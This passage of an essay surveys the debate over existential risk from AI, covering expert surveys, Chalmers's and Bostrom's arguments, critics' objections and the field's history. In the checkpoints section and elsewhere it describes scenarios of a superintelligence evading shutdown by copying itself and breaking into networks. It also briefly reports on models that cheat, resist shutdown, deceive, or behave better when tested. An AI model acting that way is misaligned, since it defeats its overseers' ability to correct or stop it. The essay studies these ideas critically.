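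Her objection is right in one sense, because nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction by AI against similar cases. An insurer who says that a house has a 1% chance of flooding this year can check the figure against thousands of similar houses. If one expert gives extinction by AI a 1% chance this century and another gives it 10%, nobody will be left to compare their estimates if it happens. If humanity survives, the first expert will have given that outcome a probability of 99% and the second 90%. Survival would therefore favour the first by a factor of only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which is very weak evidence about which of them had the better judgement.

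A forecaster's good record on other questions is only limited evidence that their predictions about AI risk are reliable. People who correctly predict the test scores or sales of AI products have shown that they understand the technology and its market. But the danger also depends on what goals future machines will have and how companies and governments will respond, which even these forecasters may judge poorly. Grace and colleagues cite a long study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They also give some reasons to hope that AI forecasts will be more accurate, including that technical progress is often steady over long periods and that averages of many forecasts tend to beat a typical individual's.

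However, averaging works best when people's errors are independent, and AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same numbers. In an extreme case, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their typical answer was also 10%. He did not treat this as confirmation, because the models had probably learned the figure from published polls of experts. Something similar may happen among people, and a survey that asks only for a number cannot show how many respondents worked it out for themselves.

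The 10% estimates also refer to different outcomes and time frames. The AI Impacts survey's figure includes permanent disempowerment and has no deadline. Hubinger's is for the death of everyone within a decade. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a 10% estimate from more than 270 experts for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which is for a catastrophe causing over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, within five years without further safeguards. A person could accept this last estimate and still think extinction nearly impossible.

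Surveys are much better evidence about opinion itself. Müller and Bostrom said that they wanted to "gauge the perception" and not to make well-founded predictions. Their results and the later ones refute the common claims that no serious AI researcher worries about catastrophe and that the field agrees it is likely. In the December 2024 answers, the middle half of researchers' estimates ranged from 1% to 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes this to mean that the field cannot agree on anything. It means at least that an outsider cannot settle the matter by deferring to the experts and has to look at their reasons. Surveys of researchers also cannot establish how much precaution a probability of 1% or 10% would justify.

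## The case for taking the risk seriously

Someone can think a disaster caused by superintelligence is unlikely and still think it is worth preparing for. How much preparation a small probability justifies depends on what would be lost, whether preparing would help, and what else the same people and money could do. Philosophers' arguments for precaution vary widely in how much they claim, and an objection that defeats the most ambitious arguments may not affect the most modest.

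### From a hundred thinkers to all future generations

Chalmers makes the most modest argument in his reply to his commentators. He writes that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, it is a good idea for at least a hundred people to be thinking hard about it now. A hundred people is about one in eighty million of the world's population. He doesn't derive the figure of a hundred, and he marks it as rough by adding "say".

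Chalmers's argument needs only three assumptions: that a singularity has at least about a 1% chance of happening, that it would matter a great deal if it did, and that thinking about it in advance has some chance of improving the result. He does not have to claim that the result would probably be bad, because people might also want to secure the benefits. Nor does he have to count future generations or adopt a particular theory of value. Both a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, and someone who cares mainly about her own grandchildren could accept the argument.

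Chalmers admits that thinking about the risk may not help, but he points out that nobody can judge whether it will without first doing a good deal of it. This is a better reason to start than to continue, because if a hundred capable people worked for thirty years and found nothing useful, their failure would be some evidence that the next hundred should do something else.

A stronger argument is based on the number of people now alive. There are about eight billion, so a 1% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of 80 million lives. This figure is an average weighted by probability, since in fact either everyone would die or nobody would. The 1% here is the chance of extinction, whereas Chalmers's 1% was the chance of a singularity. If the chance of a singularity is 1% and only one singularity in ten would kill everyone, the expected loss is 8 million lives.

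This argument also assumes that a 1% chance of eight billion deaths is about as bad as 80 million certain deaths. Some people would reject that equivalence, though some of them would think the gamble worse, because it could end humanity. The value of working on a risk also depends on how much the work reduces it. Work that lowered the risk by a thousandth, from 1% to 0.999%, would save 80,000 lives in expectation.

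In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) also counts everyone who might live in the future. He starts from Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. He saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because only the war that kills everyone would prevent the rest of human history.

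Bostrom calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. If our descendants also settle other stars and run minds on computers, his estimate rises to at least 10⁵² lives. He gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, and claims that lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would still be worth 10²⁰ lives. His figures actually give 10³⁰, ten billion times as many, but both numbers are so large that the error doesn't affect his conclusion.

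Bostrom's conclusion is a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole. The rule, which he calls "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He accepts that there are other moral ends.

Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. The claim about people who do not yet exist is the most disputed, since many people think we have strong reasons to make people happy but little reason to create more happy people.

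Bostrom argues that other moral views also support preventing existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams described the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. We may also have a duty to pass on what our ancestors preserved for us. These views give reasons to prevent extinction, but none requires anyone to multiply by 10¹⁶, so they support treating extinction as very serious rather than making its prevention the dominant priority. Bostrom acknowledges that the priority varies between theories, and mentions James Lenman, who argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity ends, provided it is not too soon.

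### What a sympathetic critic accepted

In his 2015 review of *Superintelligence*, Brundage accepted much of Bostrom's case. He thought the book had demolished what Bostrom calls the "null hypothesis", that people can go on ignoring the risks of superintelligence. Highly intelligent systems might be decades away or more, but he thought making them safe looked difficult enough to justify serious research at once. He was less sure of Bostrom's claim that such research was the "essential task of our age". He also expected the book to be useful even if no superintelligence ever came to dominate, because it explains how obvious safety measures can fail, which designers of weaker systems also need to know.

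Brundage did not think Bostrom had settled whether a takeoff would be fast, and he cited three doubters. Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for having many good mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster, whereas in Bostrom's growth equation progress depends on effort. Yoshua Bengio suspected that AI research might hit a wall of complexity, which he thought could also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having bigger brains than ours.

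These are reasons to think a fast takeoff is less likely, but they are far from enough to bring its probability below 1%. Bengio himself later became one of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophe.

Above all, Brundage wanted more practical advice from the book. Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Brundage found this hard to disagree with, but he found little in the book about which technologies to slow or how. Bostrom wants AI projects to collaborate, but he doesn't explain how to persuade competing companies to invest in one another. He also wants superintelligence to serve all of humanity, but people had long called for better values in the design of technology, and it was not obvious how much his version added.

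Brundage wanted rigorous accounts of what intelligence is and how far it can be improved, since disputes about takeoff depend on them. He pointed to research on "responsible innovation", which studies how societies can steer a technology while it is still developing. He also suggested designing and governing AI more democratically straight away, because it already affected billions of lives. This suggestion does not depend on superintelligence. Work on a rigorous account of intelligence has made the least progress, since in late 2026 there is still no agreed scale for comparing a machine's intelligence with a person's.

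### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

A common objection is that multiplying a tiny probability by a huge benefit can justify anything. In an example that Bostrom himself published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks a man for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fabulous reward. However little the man believes this, the mugger can name a reward so large that the expected value of handing over the wallet is positive. This implies that the man should hand it over, so something must be wrong with the reasoning.

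The table shows how the objection affects arguments that count lives. Each entry is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of lives it would end or prevent.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss, people now alive | With 10¹⁶ future lives | With 10⁵² future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10¹⁴ | 10⁵⁰ |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁶ |
| One in a trillion | 0.008 | 10,000 | 10⁴⁰ |
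| One in 10³⁰ | almost none | almost none | 10²² |

If we count only people now alive, the case weakens as the probability shrinks, and at one in a trillion there is no case left. With 10⁵² future lives, it stays strong at any probability a person could seriously estimate. Bostrom's argument shares this feature with the mugger's offer, which is absurd because of it. He says in a note that extremely small chances are an important unresolved problem for theories that add up value, but he does not pursue the problem further.

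One could ignore every probability below some threshold, but any threshold looks arbitrary, and one can split a large risk into many small ones that each fall below it. A more practical answer is that at such tiny probabilities nobody can tell whether an action helps or harms. A campaign that might lower the risk by one part in 10³⁰ might just as easily raise it by the same amount. Bostrom himself warns that people could use speculative dangers to excuse aggression or oppressive security measures, which could increase existential risk overall.

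The objection has little force against Chalmers's argument. A 1% chance is not tiny, since people insure their houses against yearly risks well below that, and he doesn't multiply it by anything astronomical. A critic might answer that the relevant probability is the chance that the work makes a difference, which is much smaller. If the risk of extinction is 1% and a hundred people can remove a thousandth of it, the chance that they save the world is one in 100,000, and each person's share of that is one in ten million. But voters in a national election can face similar odds of deciding the result, and people don't conclude that elections are a waste of time. The question is whether a society should put a hundred people to work on the problem, and a one in 100,000 chance of saving eight billion people seems worth that.

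A better objection to Chalmers is that the chance of a singularity is far below 1%. Bostrom's general reply to such claims is that a very low estimate is only as reliable as the analysis behind it. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is 1%. The possibility of a mistake alone contributes a probability of one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the original estimate.

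This argument does not work for every far-fetched danger, because it requires some reason to think the disaster would have a 1% chance if the analysis were wrong. Nobody has such a reason in the mugger's case. For AI there were some reasons in 2010, and there are many more by late 2026, since machines now do much of the intellectual work that sceptics had expected to remain beyond them. A very low estimate today would require great confidence in an argument about limits that nobody has found.

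### Other problems

Two contributors to the 2012 symposium thought other topics were more worth discussing. According to Chalmers, Drew McDermott was more worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Daniel Dennett about our dependence on the Internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if others are more important. He argued that the world has enough people for a hundred to think about the singularity while thousands think about the Internet and millions about the environment.

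This is enough to support a claim about a hundred people, because if a million people work on the environment, moving a hundred of them reduces their number by only a hundredth of one per cent. The argument is less helpful to someone choosing where to give their one career or donation. It also becomes weaker as the field grows. Far more than a hundred people now work on the dangers of advanced AI, so anyone who wants more has to show what the additional people would achieve, which Chalmers's argument was not meant to do.

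Bostrom's argument, by contrast, conflicts with McDermott's and Dennett's priorities, since maxipok ranks problems by their effect on existential risk, but it might not rank AI first. A nuclear war that permanently ended civilisation would also be an existential catastrophe, so McDermott could accept maxipok and still disagree about which catastrophe is most likely.

### Distraction from present harms

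Other critics think worrying about superintelligence does harm by drawing attention away from what AI is already doing. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, a 2017 essay by Robert Hart, collects several of them. Luciano Floridi called the worry "irresponsibly distracting". Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, saw it as a symptom of AI's "white guy problem". Affluent white men might regard a superintelligent predator as the greatest danger, she wrote, but for people who already face bias, "the threats are here". Hart gives the examples of software for predicting reoffending that was twice as likely to flag black people wrongly, and of Google showing women fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs.

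Hart takes these harms seriously but says the critics offer no evidence that concern about superintelligence distracts from them. He thinks the opposite is more likely, because that concern has brought attention and money to AI's other problems. His example is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which started with $13 million secured largely through the work of a sister centre that studies existential risk. One grant is weak evidence for a general claim, but it shows that the two causes don't always compete for money.

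The charge became much more common after 2022. Critics had rarely developed it in academic journals, so Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from interviews and opinion pieces. In their version, talk of existential risk distracts from real harms today because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist.

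Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction drew investment into AI or that it distracts politicians from present harms. They think ChatGPT explains the investment better. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, which suggests that politicians can still act on present harms when extinction is also being discussed. Swoboda and colleagues also note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products.

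The comparison with tobacco does not quite answer the critics, who claim that AI executives behave differently, and that vivid talk of future dangers makes their products look powerful while distracting from present faults. The evidence from California is better, though it concerns one governor. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test. Hoes and Gilardi found that people exposed to stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about current harms. This counts against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, but it doesn't show what happens in a government department or funding body, where staff and money are limited. Swoboda and colleagues concede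 that some trade-offs are possible. For example, removing biased material from training data may be a priority for reducing present harms but do nothing about existential ones.

The two kinds of harm also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing systems could make other existential risks worse, even without superintelligence. For instance, if false information spread by AI left governments less able to handle a pandemic, limiting it would reduce both kinds of harm. By 2026 the overlap is larger. A model that cheats on a task or resists being shut down is both a nuisance to its users and a small-scale version of what Bostrom feared, and the same researchers can study it for either reason. This weakens the charge of distraction against much technical work, but not against donors and officials who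 must choose between, say, a study of biased hiring software and one of machine takeover.

### Human failings and chances to stop

Swoboda and colleagues examine two further arguments for giving the subject less attention. One, the argument from human frailty, is that AI can endanger humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, malice and lack of foresight. On this argument, we already have good reasons to reduce these failings, so we need not spend much on scenarios in which machines take over.

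They reply that people may have to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter. A laboratory can guard against carelessness much better if it knows which careless act would be disastrous. If every mistake in building a machine counts as a human failing, it is trivially true that preventing disaster means reducing human failings, but that doesn't help anyone decide what to do. They also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough, since leading researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

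The checkpoints argument is that humanity will have many opportunities to stop. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, and so would want to preserve us, as we want to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and we could reconsider at each step towards one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off.

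Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would help much once a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to turn it off. This underrates the machine's dependence on people. If it pays people to run power stations, it still needs them, however it got the money. But it could need people alive and still keep them powerless, and permanent powerlessness is also an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. Swoboda and colleagues use a narrower definition that covers only extinction, so the dependence argument is stronger against them than against him.

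They take more seriously the chance to stop before anyone builds a superintelligence. Stopping would require people to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and agree not to. New abilities have often surprised developers, and none of the leading laboratories joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. But the danger was still mostly hypothetical to them then, and a company might act differently after a scare of its own.

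Another difficulty is that a checkpoint may not be a visible decision, such as whether to give a machine control of weapons, as the argument assumes. Up to 2026, people have given AI systems access to their files, software and accounts a little at a time because each addition was useful. Some later decisions will still be conspicuous, since nobody can automate the world's mines and chip factories unnoticed. That part of the argument holds up, and it suggests that the hundred people could usefully identify the important decisions in advance.

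### Is it too early?

In the 2010s many researchers thought it premature to prepare for machines that nobody knew how to build. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Undark, compared the fear of superintelligence to seeing better petrol engines and concluding that faster-than-light travel was near. Based on his poll, Oren Etzioni concluded that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Brundage noticed that in many newspaper articles the only argument against the worry was a list of things current AI could not do.

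Like Dafoe and Russell, Undark replies that Bostrom's argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near. But it also says that the argument rests on the logical possibility of an intelligence explosion. This concedes too much, because many disasters are logically possible and nobody prepares for them all. Precaution requires a probability high enough to worry about, such as Chalmers's 1%, and some reason to act before the danger is close.

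Bostrom argues that societies usually deal with new dangers by waiting for an accident, limiting the damage and then improving the rules, which cannot work for a disaster that leaves nobody able to learn from it. He adds that markets and governments have little incentive to prepare, because most of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot pay. Waiting for clear proof of danger could therefore be fatal, though this does not prove that preparation should begin decades ahead.

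A more serious form of the objection is that early work may turn out to be useless. Thorstad points out that safety methods designed for older expert systems, which followed logical rules, might be largely irrelevant to today's learning systems, and that today's methods might be just as irrelevant to whatever comes next. The record of the 2010s is mixed, but general ideas about what could go wrong seem to have lasted better than specific designs for preventing it. Hopes of proving mathematically that a machine would keep its values have contributed little to how companies now train their models. But researchers now test whether models resist shutdown or behave better when they recognise a test, possibilities that Omohundro and Bostrom described before such models existed.

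The complaint that there is nothing to study is largely out of date, because researchers in 2026 can experiment on general-purpose machines that plan, use tools and sometimes deceive. Researchers also now know how to begin building machines with broad abilities. Brooks's comparison may still apply to superintelligence itself, if that requires something current techniques cannot supply. Thorstad's worry about methods that do not carry over also remains, since nobody knows how closely a superintelligence would resemble the models researchers can test now.

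### Where donors should give

The dispute affects charitable giving. Thorstad says that the singularity hypothesis helped shift donations within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, from causes such as global health towards preventing existential catastrophe, including catastrophe from self-improving AI. He argues that an intelligence explosion is improbable because growth is difficult to sustain. If he is right, part of the reason for the shift disappears.

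Thorstad does not claim that the danger vanishes without an intelligence explosion. Some philosophers have argued for existential risk from AI without one, and he commends the attempt, but he thinks they have more to prove. They must explain how a slowly improving system could come to dominate its competitors, and how less powerful machines could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. Causing a financial crash or misfiring some weapons would not be enough. He notes a growing agreement that even using every existing nuclear weapon with the aim of killing everyone would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

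A more distant danger is also less urgent, because later generations will know more about the technology and have more money to spend on reducing the danger. If all goes well, they will also have fewer other problems to deal with, such as extreme poverty.

Invented figures can show how much the probability of extinction matters to a donor. Suppose that employing a hundred researchers for thirty years costs $600 million and removes a thousandth of the risk. If the risk is 1%, the researchers save an expected 80,000 people now alive, at $7,500 each. The most effective health charities save lives for several thousand dollars, so the two causes are roughly equally cost-effective. If the risk is 0.01%, the cost rises to $750,000 per life, and a donor who counts only present people should choose the health charity. A donor who accepts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would choose the researchers in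 either case, so doubts about growth weaken the argument from present lives more than they weaken his.

How much of the risk AI safety work removes is as uncertain as the risk itself, and matters just as much to whether the work is worth funding. Events up to 2026 have made it harder to leave the problem to a later generation, because the systems people want to make safe are arriving in this one. But those events have not shown that another million dollars spent on AI safety would do more good than the same sum spent preventing malaria.

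## How the subject gained academic standing

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had not shown the strong interest in the singularity that one might expect. Although Good was an eminent academic, few people appreciated his 1965 paper at the time, and later discussion took place largely outside universities. Chalmers guessed that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had put academics off, which he thought was a shame.

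Chalmers knew that Bostrom, Hanson and the roboticist Hans Moravec had already written on the subject, and that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. He wrote that others had discussed his main themes many times, and that he wanted to analyse them more carefully and bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. He presented the material at universities from New York to Delhi, and the Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010) announced a talk in Oxford that May.

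In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, one of the 2012 commentaries, Hutter called Chalmers's article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. By August 2026 the article had 427 citations in the SciVal database, which is a lot for a philosophy paper, though they include citations by critics as well as by people who agreed with Chalmers.

### Institutes, money and an open letter

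Many of the people involved had met through an online discussion group run by the Extropy Institute in California, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian's (2015) New Yorker profile of Bostrom. The group was for people who hoped that technology would end disease and even death, and who wanted superintelligence to help achieve this. Bostrom joined in 1996 as a graduate student in London. A year later he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was less libertarian and more academic in spirit. In 2002 he introduced the term "existential risk" in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

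The Singularity Institute began operating from Silicon Valley in 2005. Yudkowsky, its main founder, had also belonged to the Extropian group. The organisation changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and never became part of a university. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with money from the technology millionaire James Martin. Oxford closed it in April 2024. By the institute's own account, the philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising funds in 2020. By 2024 researchers at many other universities and companies were working on the same questions, so the closure is weak evidence that the subject had lost standing.

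The astrophysicist Martin Rees and others founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016 with $13 million in funding, which Undark credits largely to the older centre's efforts.

Most AI researchers took no part in this. Their main professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had given almost no attention to the social effects of AI before Eric Horvitz of Microsoft became its president in 2007. He organised a meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic research. Most participants doubted there would be an intelligence explosion, and Bart Selman, who helped to organise the meeting, recalled the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term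 questions, was still uncomfortable saying that people were 99% certain to be safe for fifty years. The panel wanted more technical work before anyone assessed the danger, but thought near-term problems deserved more attention.

In January 2015, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, hosted a closed meeting in Puerto Rico. He invited AI researchers, legal scholars and people who worried about superintelligence, and someone advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fights. The meeting produced an open letter calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which many prominent researchers signed. The signatures show that the subject had become respectable, but not how many signatories agreed with Bostrom, since even a person who thought superintelligence impossible could have signed.

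Bostrom's book had come out between the two meetings, but AI had also improved a great deal. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, predicted that getting machines to describe what an image shows would take at least twenty more years of basic research. A month later Google announced a system that captioned photographs. Good's argument had persuaded few AI researchers in the fifty years since he published it, so surprises like this probably did more to change their minds than any new argument.

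Money also helped the subject gain standing. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants on AI safety, and Khatchadourian reports that academics applied for the money instead of mocking him. Musk also gave Bostrom's institute $1.5 million for a unit to work on policy. These sums were large for a field with so few people, though small for the technology industry, where Google had reportedly paid half a billion dollars for the AI company DeepMind.

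The book succeeded with the public sooner than with AI researchers. It was a bestseller, Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, and the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important. *The Singularity Prophets* (2020), a hostile account in *Current Affairs*, complains that Bostrom and Tegmark had been "remarkably successful at seducing audiences", including one at United Nations headquarters.

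### Why many AI researchers kept away

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Duke University, tried to explain his colleagues' reluctance in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016). Bostrom had spoken that February at the association's annual conference in Phoenix. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave him undeserved credibility. On a panel afterwards, Etzioni drew supportive laughter by pointing out that the talk contained no data, though he acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. Most researchers were indifferent and went back to their work.

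Conitzer thinks the reason lies in the history of the field. Early AI programs did impressive things with toy problems but failed on real ones. AI got a bad name in universities and lost funding during what researchers call an "AI winter". Those who stayed learned to avoid anything that looked like hype, and many people in machine learning stopped calling their work AI. Those who kept the name often worked on narrower technical problems, such as the automated planning and scheduling used on the Hubble Space Telescope. Very little of the research at major AI conferences was philosophical. When Tegmark asked another panel in Phoenix whether they would want an artificial assistant to be conscious, nobody volunteered an answer.

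Researchers also knew they were bad at predicting their own field. Most had dismissed the work that led to deep learning until it began to produce results. Forecasting to the end of the century seemed hopeless to them, since the same number of years earlier, Turing had not yet published the 1936 paper that laid the foundations of computer science. They also had budgets to protect. During the conference, someone at another scientific meeting called for a tenth of AI research funding to go to studying AI's effects on society.

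This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that superintelligence is near, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the claim that it would be dangerous whenever it came. If experts cannot foresee the next five years, they also cannot rule out much in the next fifty. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, Geoffrey Hinton told Bostrom that he expected no human-level AI before 2070. By 2026 he was calling a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate. Conitzer concluded that the people who know most about AI "cannot be complacent". He disclosed that he and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong held a grant from the Future of Life Institute for work on how machines could make ethical decisions.

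### Suspicions about motives

Other writers have tried to explain why people believe in the danger, or reject it, without going through the arguments. Jaron Lanier, a technology commentator who worked at Microsoft, told Khatchadourian that the dispute appeared to be about technology but was "really about religion". He thought people were using a story about the end of days to cope with the human condition.

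Some details in the profile support this. Bostrom has paid a cryonics company to freeze his body when he dies, in the hope that someone will one day revive him or upload his mind, and he compares the merging of digital minds to religious ideas of heaven. But other people came to the worry in different ways. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, thought that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and Russell co-wrote a leading AI textbook. Bostrom had also looked forward to superintelligence since he was a student, so wishful thinking should have led him to play down the danger.

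Even if Lanier were right about everyone's motives, superintelligence could still be dangerous. If some people would fear it whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is evidence of neither danger nor safety, and we have to judge the probability from other evidence. Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for something, as readers of expert surveys do. They matter much less for Chalmers's premises or Bostrom's theses, which anyone can examine without knowing either man's motives.

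In *October Newsletter*, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, announced a 2018 paper on scepticism about superintelligence as a political tool. He calls scepticism politicised when people express it in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. His model is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s encouraged doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. AI companies might do the same if superintelligence promised large profits. They would have an advantage that tobacco companies lacked, because many of the experts on the danger are also building the technology. Baum compares this to having agronomists who grow tobacco study whether it causes cancer.

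In 2018 Baum found only hints that people were dismissing the danger out of self-interest. Some academics seemed to be protecting their field's reputation, and executives such as Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger, but nobody was running advertising campaigns and much of the scepticism looked honest. Since then the heads of several AI companies have warned of the danger. Baum had allowed for this, since a company might express concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation. But if denying the danger and warning of it can both serve a company's interests, we cannot infer its motives from which it does. Baum's own institute also has an interest in people taking such risks seriously.

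Contrary to Baum, Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence themselves do "very intentional political work". It also argues that governments now focus on speculative future systems, though it acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act also tries to regulate present harms.

The artist and researcher Dejan Grba makes the broadest attack. His *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) traces speculation about AI to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of technology companies. He says that in stories about superintelligence, one can usually replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. He adds that most scholars of existential risk are white men from rich countries, that technology entrepreneurs fund much of their work, and that the community has had scandals. In 2024 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur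 and vocal effective altruist, received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud and related crimes. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropian list in 1996.

Researchers' similar backgrounds and shared wealthy funders affect how far one should trust the field's choice of problems, though they do not refute any argument. Such a group may overlook dangers that others would notice, or prefer remedies that suit its funders. Funding also affects how many papers each side publishes, so the number of papers is a poor guide to who is right.

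Grba is less convincing on the arguments themselves. He objects that a program would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom claims only that power would be a useful means to other purposes. He also says that Bostrom does not explain how superintelligence would emerge, although the book discusses several routes to it. A better point is that nobody can define intelligence precisely enough to measure progress towards superintelligence, and that forecasters of an unprecedented event have nothing to check their methods against. This is a problem for any confident prediction, whether of disaster or that nothing will happen.

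*Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, likewise argues that these ideas attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley, and that their supporters assume technology always advances. The second criticism may be fair to some popular writers but not to Chalmers, whose conclusion allows that people might decide to stop.

### How the arguments changed

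Many defenders changed their reasons for worrying about AI while critics were questioning their motives. According to Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, an essay from his time at Bostrom's institute, Bostrom locates the danger in machines with the wrong goals in *Superintelligence*, assumes that their abilities will increase suddenly, and concludes that a catastrophe is likely.

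Much of the case depends on a sudden jump in AI capability. If progress were gradual, competitors would have time to keep up with the leading AI. People could also learn by trial and error, since AIs that deceive clumsily would probably appear before AIs that deceive well.

By 2019 the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace no longer assumed a jump in capability, but they still worried about machines' goals. They argued that if advanced AIs spread through the economy before anyone knows how to align them with human values, those values will gradually lose their influence over the future. This requires machines to be far more capable than people, but not one machine to be far more capable than the rest. One reader of Adamczewski's essay replied that people might notice a fault in the machines' goals while the machines were still weak, but be unable to fix it and keep using them because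 they were still useful.

Russell's *Human Compatible*, also from 2019, argues at book length that the goals people give AI can be dangerous, without assuming a sudden intelligence explosion. He criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. For example, social media software designed to get clicks can show people what they like, but it can also change their tastes so that their clicks become easier to predict. This software is not superintelligent, but a more capable machine would pursue the same slightly wrong objective more effectively. Russell proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are initially uncertain what they are. Such a machine would have a reason to let people correct it or switch it off, because they might know something about their preferences that it does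 not.

Grba objects that Russell treats human interests as universal and free of conflict. Russell does discuss what a machine should do when people want different things, but he does not solve the problem.

Other arguments were also in circulation. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, reports finding at least six among people at one conference, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest. This variety could be a strength, since if six independent arguments each had a 5% chance of being right, there would be a 26% chance that at least one was. But keeping a conclusion after changing the reasons for it is also a little suspicious, because people who had made up their minds in advance would do the same.

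Ngo considered three explanations for the change. One was that readers had misunderstood the original arguments, or that only the emphasis had shifted. He thought either of the other two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Some readers of Adamczewski's essay doubted that so much had changed. They pointed out that people who had not yet joined this community had surely worried about the misuse of AI in 2010, and that the early worry about whether a self-modifying machine would keep its values had never depended on sudden growth.

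Some of the criticism of the older case came from inside Bostrom's institute. Adamczewski credits many of his ideas to Ben Garfinkel, a researcher there. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published a long interview with Garfinkel, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. This internal criticism does not fit Lanier's comparison with religion very well, although religions have internal critics too.

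### Into the philosophy journals

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the subject reached journals that philosophers in other specialities read. In 2024 Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini published "Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk" in *Philosophy Compass*, which publishes peer-reviewed surveys from across the discipline.

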